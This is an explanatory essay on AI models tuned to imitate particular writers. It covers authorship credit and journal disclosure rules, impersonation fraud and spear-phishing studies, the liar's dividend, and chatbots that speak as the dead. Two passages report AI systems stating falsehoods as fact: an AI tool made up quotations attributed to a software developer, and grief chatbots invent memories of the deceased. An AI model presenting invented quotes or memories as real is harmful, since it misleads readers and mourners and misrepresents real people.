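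So people seem to think that past work can partly earn someone credit, but that no tool reduces their responsibility. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* describes a follow-up with 774 British participants, who also gave an artist more credit and saw the artist more as the author when the image generator had been tuned on the artist's own work. But the Robin experiment told all its participants how the post was produced. Petrie's subscribers don't have that information, and the participants weren't asked whether Robin should have told readers.

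### Three ethicists build models of themselves

Three of the researchers behind the Robin experiment, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, had already tried the technology on their own work. In *AUTOGEN* ("AI Unique Tailored Output GENerator", 2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues tuned a separate copy of GPT-3 on the scholarly writing of each of the three and a fourth copy on all of it together.

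The team gave the models the title and abstract of a real or invented paper and had them draft the introduction. They compared these drafts with ordinary GPT-3's. The tuned models were less consistent, but many of their drafts were better in format, style and overall quality. Some also contained better new ideas, although the team saw more promise in the prose than in the ideas.

The evaluation was informal, and it can't show whether the model improved because it learned Savulescu's style or because it learned the general form of an ethics paper. Ordinary GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions as a chatbot is, and tuning it on any set of ethics papers would have taught it what an introduction looks like. To show that the model had learned to write like Savulescu, the team would have needed to compare it with a model tuned on another ethicist's papers, using judges who didn't know which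 was which.

### Picking out the real Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) ran a blind test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. With the agreement of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on his writings. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four of its answers to each, without choosing the best ones. For each question, participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

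Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. A simple calculation gives a sense of how often the experts truly recognised him. If they recognised his answer in a share k of cases and guessed at random in the rest, then

k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.51

which makes k about 0.39. The real process was messier, because a machine answer could actively mislead. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Among the other participants, readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people without that background were close to chance.

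The test was hard on the experts because the model had four chances to produce a convincing answer and Dennett had only one. It also measured only whether an answer sounded like Dennett. A scholar who plans to publish a model's answer needs to know whether she agrees with it, and an expert mistaking it for hers doesn't show that she does. Dennett might have rejected the answers that fooled experts on his work. Schwitzgebel and colleagues advise anyone who builds such a model to get the person's permission and label the output clearly.

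Both projects date from an early stage of the technology. Porsdam Mann and colleagues later rebuilt their models on GPT-3.5 and found that the new versions stayed coherent for longer and handled unfamiliar prompts better. Since then, as described earlier, expert readers have preferred passages by models tuned on well-known authors to the work of trained human imitators. Complaints from 2023 that a model of a scholar produces unreliable facts and few original ideas were reasonable about GPT-3, but they are weak evidence about what a scholar could build today. The objections that matter most are therefore those that would apply even to a much better model.

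### More papers, and more of the same

*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, summarises and answers eight *American Journal of Bioethics* commentaries on AUTOGEN. Its central idea is co-creation, which means that a person must shape, check and edit whatever a model produces and stay responsible for it.

Several commentators expected scholars to publish far more papers. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini thought that such models would make it easier to write up poor ideas or repackage old ones. Alexandre Erler worried about peer reviewers, who already have too much to do, and about scholars who can't keep up with their reading. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accepted that higher productivity would probably lead employers to expect more of everyone. They asked editors, funders and universities to reward quality over quantity, and pointed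 out that scholars could use the time saved to work a four-day week.

The four-day week is the least convincing part of this reply. If promotion depends on publishing more than one's colleagues, a scholar who takes Fridays off falls behind one who doesn't, even if both would prefer the shorter week. Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede in the same reply that only a radical change in how institutions fund and evaluate research would properly relieve this pressure. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a later review, describes the same burden in medicine, where a growing volume of text looks publishable and takes up reviewers' time without necessarily offering more insight.

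Other commentators, Laacke and Gauckler, noted that a person's writing also reflects their prejudices and blind spots, which a model trained on it may reproduce in new papers. The reply was that people also reproduce their prejudices when they write without a model, and that a model can help to find them. This is fair but incomplete, because a scholar writing without a model can leave behind an opinion she held in 2012, whereas a model tuned on her whole career has been trained on both that opinion and the one that replaced it.

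Erler extended the worry from style to thought. If many scholars take inspiration from the same few models, he argued, the models will increasingly influence which topics they choose and what they conclude. He considered this a greater danger with general models than with personalised ones. Zohny, another commentator, welcomed some uniformity of style, since academics often write obscurely and language models usually write clearly.

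There is some evidence that academic vocabulary has become more uniform since language models became available. The life-sciences review cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that found this shift. Models tuned on individual scholars might slow it, because each would keep its owner's vocabulary. The drawback is that the owner's prose might stop changing.

### Who would benefit

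A scholar needs a large body of work to train a good model, so AUTOGEN seems to favour people who have already published a great deal. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect. To counter it, Zohny proposed that junior scholars could tune models on the work of senior ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues saw little difficulty with a version of this in which a disabled scholar who had been unable to publish much used a supervisor's papers, with permission, and gradually replaced them with her own.

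Permission would make this acceptable to the supervisor, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit. In the same reply, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they couldn't properly claim authorship of text from a model of Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who writes about digital duplicates, although Nyholm himself perhaps could. Participants in the Robin experiment thought that a tuned model's user earns credit through their own past work. If so, a junior scholar who borrows a supervisor's model hasn't done that work and would have to earn credit through what she adds.

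The case for AUTOGEN is stronger for a scholar who can no longer write because of illness or age. Varma, drawing partly on personal experience, welcomed this use and said language models could also open academic life to people who would otherwise never have got in. Varma also warned that some impairments prevent people from using the software, and that relying on it too heavily may weaken the skills a person still has.

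### Whether ethics can be done this way

Laacke and Gauckler's deeper objection was that ethical inquiry requires someone to consider the perspectives of the people a decision affects, partly through empathy. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agreed that language models are probably not conscious and so feel no empathy. They replied that models can still combine opposing opinions into statements that people accept, and write text that readers rate as at least as empathetic as a human's.

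That reply addresses the quality of the text more than the objection. Someone can write a considerate paragraph about patients without thinking about any actual patients, but a human ethicist working to a deadline can do that too. The objection is strongest against a person who publishes the paragraph without thinking the question through, and much weaker against someone who has spoken to patients and uses a model to express what she learned.

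Laacke and Gauckler also doubted that a model could summarise an argument properly. In their reply, Porsdam Mann and colleagues included a paragraph summarising Laacke and Gauckler's commentary, and later revealed that Anthropic's Claude 2 had written it. They called the summary relatively comprehensive and fair.

The demonstration also illustrates a different objection, by the philosopher Gary Ostertag. He writes that readers assume by default that somebody has produced a text in good faith, so they trust it to be true and coherent. He argues that nobody has meant anything by a machine-written text, and the assumption lets errors through. Readers of the reply would have taken the paragraph about Laacke and Gauckler for its authors' own reading of the commentary until they reached the disclosure.

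Porsdam Mann and colleagues gave Ostertag three answers. The first is that automated weather reports and medical diagnostics are meaningful although no one composes each message. The second is that language models learn from sentences that people did mean. The third is that when an author checks a draft, corrects it where needed and approves it, the final text reflects the author's own intention, even if nothing was changed.

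The last answer is the best, and it would justify Claude's paragraph, since the authors evidently read it with care. But it depends on the author actually checking the text. Robin skimmed the post before publishing it, and so approved it only in a weak sense. A tuned model may make skimming more tempting, because people can easily mistake a draft full of their own phrases for their considered opinion.

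Checking may also come too late. Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, argue that scientific writing is itself a form of thinking and that handing it to a model risks separating the two. Trying to write an introduction can show a scholar that her argument doesn't work, but a model will usually write the introduction anyway. Their claim is an argument, not an experimental result, and it matters more for some passages than others. A scholar loses little by delegating the description of a standard method, but may lose a lot by delegating the paragraph that states her thesis.

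### Does a good draft count as one's own achievement?

In his commentary, Nyholm imagined an AUTOGEN that worked perfectly and doubted that its output would count as an enhancement of the scholar's own work. He pointed out that when other philosophers write in the manner of Saul Kripke, nobody thinks Kripke's performance has improved. He also imagined a scholar who, because of severe impairments, secretly relies on such a model for everything. If colleagues kept using the model after the scholar's death, the new papers wouldn't be the scholar's achievements, and Nyholm saw no clear reason to judge the papers it produced during the scholar's life differently. He suggested treating the model's output more like the work of a co-author.

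Nyholm also offered a more ordinary comparison, in which experts on a researcher's past work write something new for her, and she edits it slightly and publishes it under her name. He thought the experts would deserve most of the credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied that much biomedical research works roughly this way, with junior colleagues producing papers that the head of the laboratory edits and signs as senior author. They added that Renaissance painters employed whole workshops and took all the credit.

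These examples show that institutions have tolerated several arrangements, which does little to defend any one of them. The laboratory example arguably helps Nyholm, because the junior colleagues appear on the paper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues have a better reply, which is that a model can't suffer an injustice when nobody credits it. This removes the complaint that a junior colleague would have, but it doesn't help a rival job candidate whose papers took ten times the effort, or a hiring committee that reads a publication list as evidence of what a candidate can do.

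Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that people should get credit in proportion to the amount and quality of what they contribute. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly calls for new norms of attribution and for enough human effort and originality to deserve praise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would allow scholars with impairments full credit even when the model does most of the work, on grounds of fairness and inclusion. That exception is easiest to accept when the scholar has the ideas and the model supplies only the prose. In Nyholm's case, the model supplies everything, and the reader learns nothing about what the scholar now thinks.

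### What journals require

Scholarly publishing has written rules about authorship, partly because undisclosed ghostwriters were common in some fields, including medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions, which Draxler and colleagues summarise. To be an author, a person must:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data
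- draft the work or revise it critically
- approve the version for publication
- take responsibility for all aspects of the work

A language model can't take responsibility for the text it drafts. The ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, say that authors should not list an AI tool as an author and remain fully responsible for accuracy, integrity and attribution. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a study of machine-rewritten surgical abstracts, cites this guidance as current and adds that journals' policies on AI-assisted writing vary. Nature and the preprint server arXiv had adopted rules against AI authors by early 2023, after a few papers listed a chatbot as an author. Both recommended mentioning the tool in the methods section instead.

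Some editors would also restrict what models are used for. In *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship*, 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals, or their delegates, agreed on 59 statements over three rounds of consultation. They accept models for limited tasks if authors fully disclose the use and verify all the output. They regard original ideas as strictly human work, and they don't want models to generate data, references, conclusions or whole manuscripts. The statements are guidance from one specialty, but they suggest what cautious editors will accept.

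*Segmented Versus Global Optimization of Intraocular Lens Constants Across Axial Length*, a paper about lens implants for the eye, contains a fairly thorough declaration of AI use. It states that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 helped the authors draft and edit the text but generated no data or references. The authors say that the concept, methods and conclusions are their own, and they take full responsibility for the content.

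### Do the rules fit a model of the author?

Suppose an ethicist tunes a model on sixty of her papers, has it draft an article and copies the wording of that declaration. The rule on responsibility works as well for her as for anyone else. She can meet the condition about drafting or critical revision by reworking the draft thoroughly, though probably not by changing a few words. However, readers would learn almost nothing from the model's name about whose writing it was tuned on, which is the most unusual fact in this case.

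*Disclosure is not documentation* argues that the name of a tool matters less than its function. Readers need to know what the author asked the system to do, what material she entered, how she evaluated the output and whether it influenced the argument. For a tuned model, that material must include the training texts. The ethicist could write that she tuned the model on 60 of her papers, 25 of them co-authored, that it drafted the introduction and the second section from her outline, and that she rewrote the second section and checked every reference. This is one sentence longer than the usual declaration and answers most questions a reader might have.

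Training a model on joint papers raises questions about the ethicist's co-authors more sharply than using a general chatbot does. Porsdam Mann and colleagues left open whether people whose writing helped to train a model should become co-authors of what it produces. Under the ICMJE's conditions they shouldn't, unless they also help with the new paper, approve it and take responsibility for it. The ethicist should instead ask her co-authors for permission to use the joint papers, and acknowledge them. She also needs to check the draft for recycled sentences. If it repeats a passage that a co-author wrote, she is plagiarising, whoever owns the copyright, and if it repeats one of hers, she may be presenting old work as new.

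The anaesthesia editors' restriction on ideas is harder to apply. AUTOGEN's makers counted new ideas among its successes, so the guidelines would not permit their use of it. But when a model tuned on the ethicist's papers suggests combining an argument from 2015 with one from 2021, it isn't obvious that the idea is someone else's. When a colleague makes a useful suggestion, a scholar customarily develops it, publishes it as her own argument and thanks the colleague in a note. She could disclose the model's suggestion the same way, but a flat prohibition would give her a reason to conceal it.

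Honest disclosure also depends on how journals ask. Few of Draxler and colleagues' participants thought to credit the AI when given an empty field, but most credited it when it appeared on a list. Journals could therefore ask authors directly on the submission form whether they used a model further trained on their own or anyone else's writing, and which sections it drafted. Participants in the Robin experiment gave 12 to 25 points less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand, so authors have a motive to hide that they used one. They have less reason to hide a model trained on their own writing, provided that readers learn whose writing it was trained on.

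### Reviews and reference letters

Readers can assess much of the evidence in a scientific paper without knowing who chose the words, but a peer review depends more on its writer. An editor sends a manuscript to a particular expert for her judgement, and a model tuned on her earlier reviews could imitate her usual criticisms before she has read a page. The anaesthesia editors reject machine-written review reports altogether. A narrower rule would let the expert use a model to turn her notes into prose, provided she has read the manuscript and decided for herself what is wrong with it, and the model keeps the manuscript confidential.

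Reference letters depend on their writer even more, because a committee can rarely check their contents. Bietti and Bangerter argue that text that takes little effort to produce changes what a scientific paper signals, and the same reasoning applies to letters. When a detailed letter took an hour to write, its length was some evidence that the professor thought the student was worth that time. A model tuned on her old letters could produce fifty in an afternoon, all in her usual warm tone.

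A recommendation letter can still inform the committee if the professor supplies the observations, such as how the student handled a failed experiment and how the student compares with others from the same year, and the model only phrases them. If the model invents the failed experiment, the professor's signature makes matters worse, because the professor is vouching for something she never saw.

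## Impersonation and fraud in another person's written voice

A professor who signs a reference letter that a model wrote has at least approved it. The stranger who emails Joan Petrie's editor as Petrie has no approval from her, and he gets her next fee only if the editor believes that the message is hers. His impersonation has four parts:

- The claimed source is Petrie, because the email carries her name.
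- The claim is false, because she neither wrote nor approved the message.
- The editor relies on it and changes her payment details.
- Harm follows when her fee goes to the stranger.

Any of these can be missing. If Petrie had asked her accountant to send the email, the claim would be true enough. If the editor deletes the email, nobody has relied on it, and the stranger has only made an attempt. A colleague who sends the editor a birthday greeting in Petrie's name deceives him but does little harm.

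### What a good imitation adds

A language model can imitate Petrie's style, but a fraudster has several other ways to get an editor to believe and act on a message.

| What the stranger uses | What it does for him | Does it need her style? |
|---|---|---|
| Her real email account | Makes the source look certain | No |
| A similar address, or her name on another account | Makes the source look right at a glance | No |
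| A plausible request | Gives the editor no reason to wonder | No, but he must know something about how the paper pays her |
| Urgency or secrecy | Discourages the editor from checking | No |
| Prose that sounds like her | Keeps the editor from noticing that something is off | Yes |

Style matters most when the other evidence of who sent a message is weak. The editor will probably forgive an odd phrase in a message from Petrie's real account, but if he has never seen the address before, the prose may be the only thing that seems like her. Style also matters more over a fortnight of correspondence than in two lines about a bank account, which contain hardly any of it. An editor who has worked with her for twenty years is harder to fool than a payroll clerk who has never read her emails.

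Some invented figures show how these factors combine. Suppose the editor accepts the sender's address half the time. When he does, he finds the request plausible 60% of the time, and he then has a 40% chance of going ahead without checking. Finally, he has an 80% chance of overlooking the wrong style. The fraud succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096

or about 10%. A perfect imitation raises the last factor to 1 and the total to 12%. Breaking into her account raises the first factor to nearly 1 and the total to about 19%. If the editor phones Petrie about almost every change of bank details, the 0.4 might fall to 0.02, and the total would drop to about half of one per cent. The sum is too simple in one respect, since a familiar style may also make him less inclined to phone.

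### Experiments with targeted phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, send money or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person, using details about them. In late 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues published a trial in which they sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received emails that a language model had researched and written on its own, 54% clicked the link. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails. With about 25 people per group, the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the model and the experts, but the gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to attribute to chance.

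Two studies from 2026 asked people what they thought of such emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) recruited employed people, collected information about their roles and workplaces, and had a model write spear-phishing emails with varying amounts of that detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They also explained which details had persuaded them and which had made them suspicious.

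*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) concerns attacks that draw on people's public social media posts. Each participant in its user study viewed five emails, two of which were harmless. The other three were spear-phishing emails, which a language model had written for one group and which came from an industry collection of real examples for the second group. The researchers asked how suspicious the emails seemed. They did not test whether targeted people would fall for them, because that would have raised substantial ethical concerns.

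Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks because people pay attention to an email they are judging for a study, but may not when they are clearing an inbox. What they say they would do may therefore make them look more careful than they are. The 2024 trial recorded what people did, but it used older models.

All three studies tested how well a model could tailor a message to its recipient, not how well it could write in the voice of a sender the recipient knows. *Engineered Persuasion* includes an exploratory analysis of "impersonation style", but the term refers to how the model portrayed the sender. A direct test would send the same request from the same address twice, once in a colleague's style and once in plain prose, and compare the results. The closest evidence so far is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which human judges often mistook messages from email-tuned models for genuine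 ones.

According to Gupta and Ishihara, a 2023 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that language models could help with fraud and phishing, and specifically mentioned their capacity to impersonate the style of particular people or groups. The report warned about what the technology could do before most of the tests of how well models do it.

### What the loss figures count

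The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime. Its category "business email compromise" would include the email about Petrie's fee and other scams that trick businesses into sending money to the wrong account. The table gives figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) for that category and two others that often involve a false identity.

| Type of crime in 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
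|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |

Complaints that mention AI make up about 0.5% of the business email cases and 1% of the losses. The average loss was about $224,000 in those complaints, compared with $123,000 across the whole category, but only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

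None of these figures shows how many criminals imitated a particular person's writing style. The AI label means only that the complaint mentioned AI, and a bookkeeper who has paid a false invoice usually can't tell whether software wrote the email. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved. For these reasons, 135 is probably far too low. But the label also covers cloned speech, so some of the 135 complaints may have nothing to do with written text. The FBI describes chat generators as producing "official-sounding emails", and a criminal who has one write a polite, correct email in a chief executive's name has used AI without imitating how that executive writes.

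The true number of cases with an imitated personal style could therefore be a few dozen or many thousands. The report also can't be used to establish a trend, because its figures for 2023 and 2024 don't include the AI label.

### Messages in Marco Rubio's name

In mid-June 2025 someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, by text and voicemail. The State Department warned its embassies in a cable dated 3 July. According to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025), the department wrote that the impostor probably meant to manipulate people with "AI-generated text and voice messages" to gain access to information or accounts.

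Officials described the quality of the imitation differently. One told the Washington Post that the impostor had used AI to mimic both Rubio's spoken voice and his writing style, The Independent reported. Another said that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated", according to Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. They could both be right, since a message that imitates Rubio's style well may still fail if it comes from an account the recipient doesn't recognise. But the claim about his writing style comes from one unnamed official, and a foreign minister who seldom gets texts from Rubio has little to compare the message with.

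Earlier in 2025, prominent people received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The messages did not come from her number, but Lee writes, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Such a list shows whom Wiles might plausibly write to, though it doesn't help anyone imitate her writing.

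The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes the wider pattern, which dates back to at least 2023. The impostor chats briefly about a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. The impostor later asks for money, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone else, or a code that gives access to the target's contact list, which can be used to find new targets. Because the opening messages are short and about the target's own subject, knowing about the target probably helps the impostor more than knowing how the official writes.

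### A chief executive and his lawyer

In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took at least $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). The alleged fraud typically began with an email from an e-signature service, in which someone posing as the company's chief executive told an employee about a "confidential financial transaction" and asked for a signed non-disclosure agreement. The employee then had to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the gang also impersonated. Prosecutors say the men used AI to fake the voices and images of executives and lawyers.

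A British financial technology company lost almost $11.6 million, and a Missouri hospital system lost $4.8 million. The charges remain unproven, and lawyers for one defendant, Guy Sheetrit, say he had no involvement.

If the allegations are true, the email barely had to imitate the chief executive's style. It identified its supposed sender and gave a reason for secrecy, which made it awkward for the employee to ask a colleague. The lawyer then seemed to confirm the request independently, although the employee had reached him through the same criminals. One of the men is also said to have used a very old method, reading his part as a lawyer from a handwritten script.

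### Books, quotations and confessions

Some impersonators want something other than money, and some harm the person they imitate more than the person who receives the message. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, an American who writes about publishing, reported on her website that Amazon was selling about half a dozen books under her name that she hadn't written. Some also appeared on her profile at Goodreads, a book review site that Amazon owns. She suspected that a model had written them, because the text resembled answers she had got from ChatGPT. When she complained, Amazon asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark. She hadn't, and Amazon closed the case. It removed the books after her account spread online.

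All four parts of impersonation are present. The cover named a false source, customers relied on it, and they paid for a book Friedman had never seen, which put her reputation for good advice at risk. The imitation may still have been poor. Online customers choose a book mainly by its author's name, subject and cover, so they have already paid by the time the prose disappoints them. They may then conclude that Friedman has become a bad writer, so a clumsy fake could hurt her more than a good one.

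Invented quotations do similar damage on a smaller scale. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed them to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. This was apparently a mistake, which separates it morally and legally from fraud. But readers got a false idea of what Shambaugh had said, just as they would have if someone had meant to deceive them. Putting words in quotation marks is also a stronger claim than a chatbot's "in the style of" answer, because it means that the person used exactly those words.

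Forgery meant to discredit someone is much older than AI. In October 1924, four days before a British general election, the Daily Mail published a letter in which Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, appeared to urge British communists towards revolution. Historians now generally regard it as a forgery. Few of the paper's readers could have known how Zinoviev wrote, and the letter was convincing because it matched what many of them already feared.

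Style would matter more in an impersonation of someone like Petrie, whose readers know her prose well. Suppose an anonymous account posts a screenshot of an email in which she offers a bank a friendly column for $5,000. Readers can't check the sender's address in a screenshot, so they have to judge by whether the offer is plausible and whether it sounds like her. A model could imitate her dry tone and add a remark about her father. Gupta and Ishihara warn that people may face public criticism, or have to answer for text they never wrote. Iofinova and colleagues generated a false confession of theft from an Enron employee's emails, which shows how easy it is to produce such text.

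### Disowning a genuine message

Now suppose that Petrie did send the email to the bank. She can say that a model wrote it, and people who know how well models imitate her may believe her. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage for people who deny the truth the "liar's dividend". Impersonation can therefore harm people by leading them to doubt true messages as well as believe false ones.

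How far readers should trust a denial depends on how common forgery is and how often guilty people lie about it. Let f be the share of leaked emails that are forged, and d the share of people who falsely disown a genuine one. If everyone denies a real forgery, then

P(forged | denial) = f / (f + (1 − f)d)

If 2% of leaked emails are forged and one guilty person in five falsely denies writing theirs, about 9% of denials are true. If forgeries rise to 20% of leaks and guilty people behave as before, 56% of denials are true, and a lie becomes much more believable. But guilty people may notice this. Once all of them deny, the figure falls to 20%, and hardly anyone believes the innocent target of a forgery either. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. More forgery helps liars at first, and more lying then hurts the people whom forgers target.

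Experimental evidence for the liar's dividend is strongest for text. In *The Liar's Dividend*, first published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely dismissing a story as misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but had little effect when it was a video. The experiments concerned news stories, not private emails, but a leaked email is also text and at least as easy to fake.

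Genuine messages can lose credibility even when nobody disowns them. Melear (2026) argues in *Scammers are making the government harder to trust* that as impersonation scams multiply, US agencies find it increasingly hard to convince people that legitimate calls and texts come from the government. If Petrie really did change banks the week after her editor received a fake request, she would have the same trouble convincing the editor that her own message was real.

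### Which laws apply

Existing fraud law covers the stranger's email whether or not he used a model. In the United States, wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, and prosecutors needn't prove that the scheme succeeded. Aggravated identity theft adds two years in prison for using another person's identity, such as their name, while committing certain other crimes. Prosecutors in the $129 million case charged both, along with money laundering. Neither offence requires a convincing imitation of anyone's style. Pretending to be a federal official to obtain money, documents or anything else of value is a separate crime, relevant to the messages in Rubio's name.

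Wire fraud usually doesn't cover impersonation when nobody is after money or property, as with a forged confession that circulates around an office. Some states have broader laws. Section 528.5 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe it, so the quality of the imitation could matter in court. Petrie might also bring a civil claim over the use of her name.

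The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024 and can sue offenders for refunds and civil penalties. The rule forbids posing as a government body, a business, or an officer of either, and it counts employees and agents as officers, so it covers a fake email in a chief executive's name. It applies less clearly to a freelance columnist. The rule defines a business to include any entity that provides goods or services, which might cover Petrie's column but wouldn't cover her as a private person writing to a friend.

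When the FTC adopted the rule, it also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing surging complaints about impersonation fraud and public outcry over the harm to consumers and to the people impersonated. In the draft, published as *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), the FTC asked whether firms should be liable for supplying tools, including AI that generates text, that they know or have reason to know impostors are using. The FTC announced an informal hearing in December 2024 and held it on 17 January 2025, the latest step listed in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The rule protects Petrie's newspaper more clearly than it protects Petrie, because the ban on impersonating individuals still appears to be only a proposal.

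Even an extended rule would have little effect on a criminal abroad who doesn't expect to be caught. It would probably matter more for companies that operate openly, such as a publisher of books under false names or a service that knowingly supplies impostors.

### Confirming by a second channel

The editor can defeat most versions of the stranger's email, without judging its style, by phoning Petrie on the number he has long had for her. The FBI similarly advises people to find the supposed sender's phone number independently and to confirm any new contact details through a channel they already trust. Replying to the email doesn't help, because the stranger will answer if he controls Petrie's account. Calling a number given in the email is no better. In the $129 million case, the employees allegedly confirmed the payment with a lawyer whom the criminals had supplied.

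The editor is also safer calling Petrie than trusting a call that seems to come from her, because the caller may be using a clone of her spoken voice. If he calls the number he already has for her, he will normally reach her phone, though someone else may have taken it, as in the murder cases described earlier. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word, and an editor and a columnist could do the same, provided they never send it by email.

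Such a check works best as a fixed rule for every change of bank details, however urgent. If the editor phones only when a message seems odd, he has no reason to phone when the imitation is good. A rule also spares him the embarrassment of seeming to distrust Petrie, and it makes a demand for secrecy easier to refuse, because he would have to break a known procedure to comply.

The FBI also advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but admits that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. An odd phrase is a good reason to phone the supposed sender, but the call is still worth making when the wording sounds familiar. Authorship verification can't replace the call either. It rejected most of the imitations that Zeng and Nini tested, but a two-line request contains very little text to analyze.

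Checking through a second channel helps the public much less. Customers who see a book under Friedman's name can look for it on her website, but few will, so the bookseller is better placed to ask her before listing it. A journalist can check a quotation with the person it is attributed to. The bank could search its own records for the leaked email, and the result would be better evidence than Petrie's denial or the email's resemblance to her columns.

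## Models that write as the dead

A posthumous voice model writes as a dead person, drawing on what that person left behind. Joan Petrie's family newsletter uses one. Because she is dead, her editor can't phone her to check a message, and nobody can ask whether she agrees with it. If the model misrepresents her, only other people can notice, and they may not know enough to do so.

### What the model has to invent

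Models that write as the dead are usually built from social media posts, emails, text messages, photos and recordings, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025). The methods are the same as for building a model of a living writer.

Different kinds of writing preserve different sides of a person. Petrie's columns would teach a model how she addressed strangers about money, and her texts to her daughter would teach it how she spoke to one person, though much of the texts' meaning depends on the daughter's replies and on things they both knew. A model that had only the columns might respond to a grieving daughter by telling her to do something with her savings account.

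Most of a person's life leaves no written record. Suppose Petrie mentioned once, in an email, that it rained at her wedding. If her daughter asks about the day, the model can repeat that it rained, but it will draw the other details from what people generally write about wet weddings and present them in Petrie's dry manner. Anything it writes about what she would have thought of a tax that Parliament introduced after her death, or whether she would have softened towards banks at eighty, is also a guess.

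SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a woman in a study at Fudan University in Shanghai who showed a photograph to a chatbot she had set up to imitate her grandmother. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had made it up. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this danger "mnemonic distortion" in a paper of November 2026. A good imitation of style makes it worse, because a false detail is more believable in a familiar voice. Even if only one message in twenty contained an invented memory, a mourner who got 30 messages a day would receive 45 such memories in a month.

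A memorial archive can't produce new text. When the daughter searches her mother's letters for "wedding", she gets only the sentence about the rain, with its date. The archive can still mislead her by what it leaves out, but every sentence in it is Petrie's. *Generative Ghosts* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker, makes the same distinction between chatbots that only replay stored material and those that produce new text in character.

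### From Roman Mazurenko to today's services

Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur, died in November 2015 after a car hit him in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a chatbot company, gathered more than 8,000 lines of his messages from people who knew him, and her engineers trained a neural network on them. Some of his friends found the resulting chatbot comforting, while others found it disturbing and refused to use it. Five years later Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose fiancée had died in 2012, made a chatbot of her without engineers' help by typing a short description of her and a few of her messages into Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built on GPT-3. He chatted with it through the night.

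Today's services differ mainly in whether the dead person took part. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that HereAfter AI markets "interactive memory", in which relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. The person must record the answers while alive. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* names two more companies, StoryFile and Eternos, in a market that offers video avatars and conversational AI trained on a dead person's data. Project December let the customer describe the dead person, who need not have known about the site. The woman in the Fudan study used a general-purpose AI platform, so even strict consent rules at specialist firms would not have stopped her.

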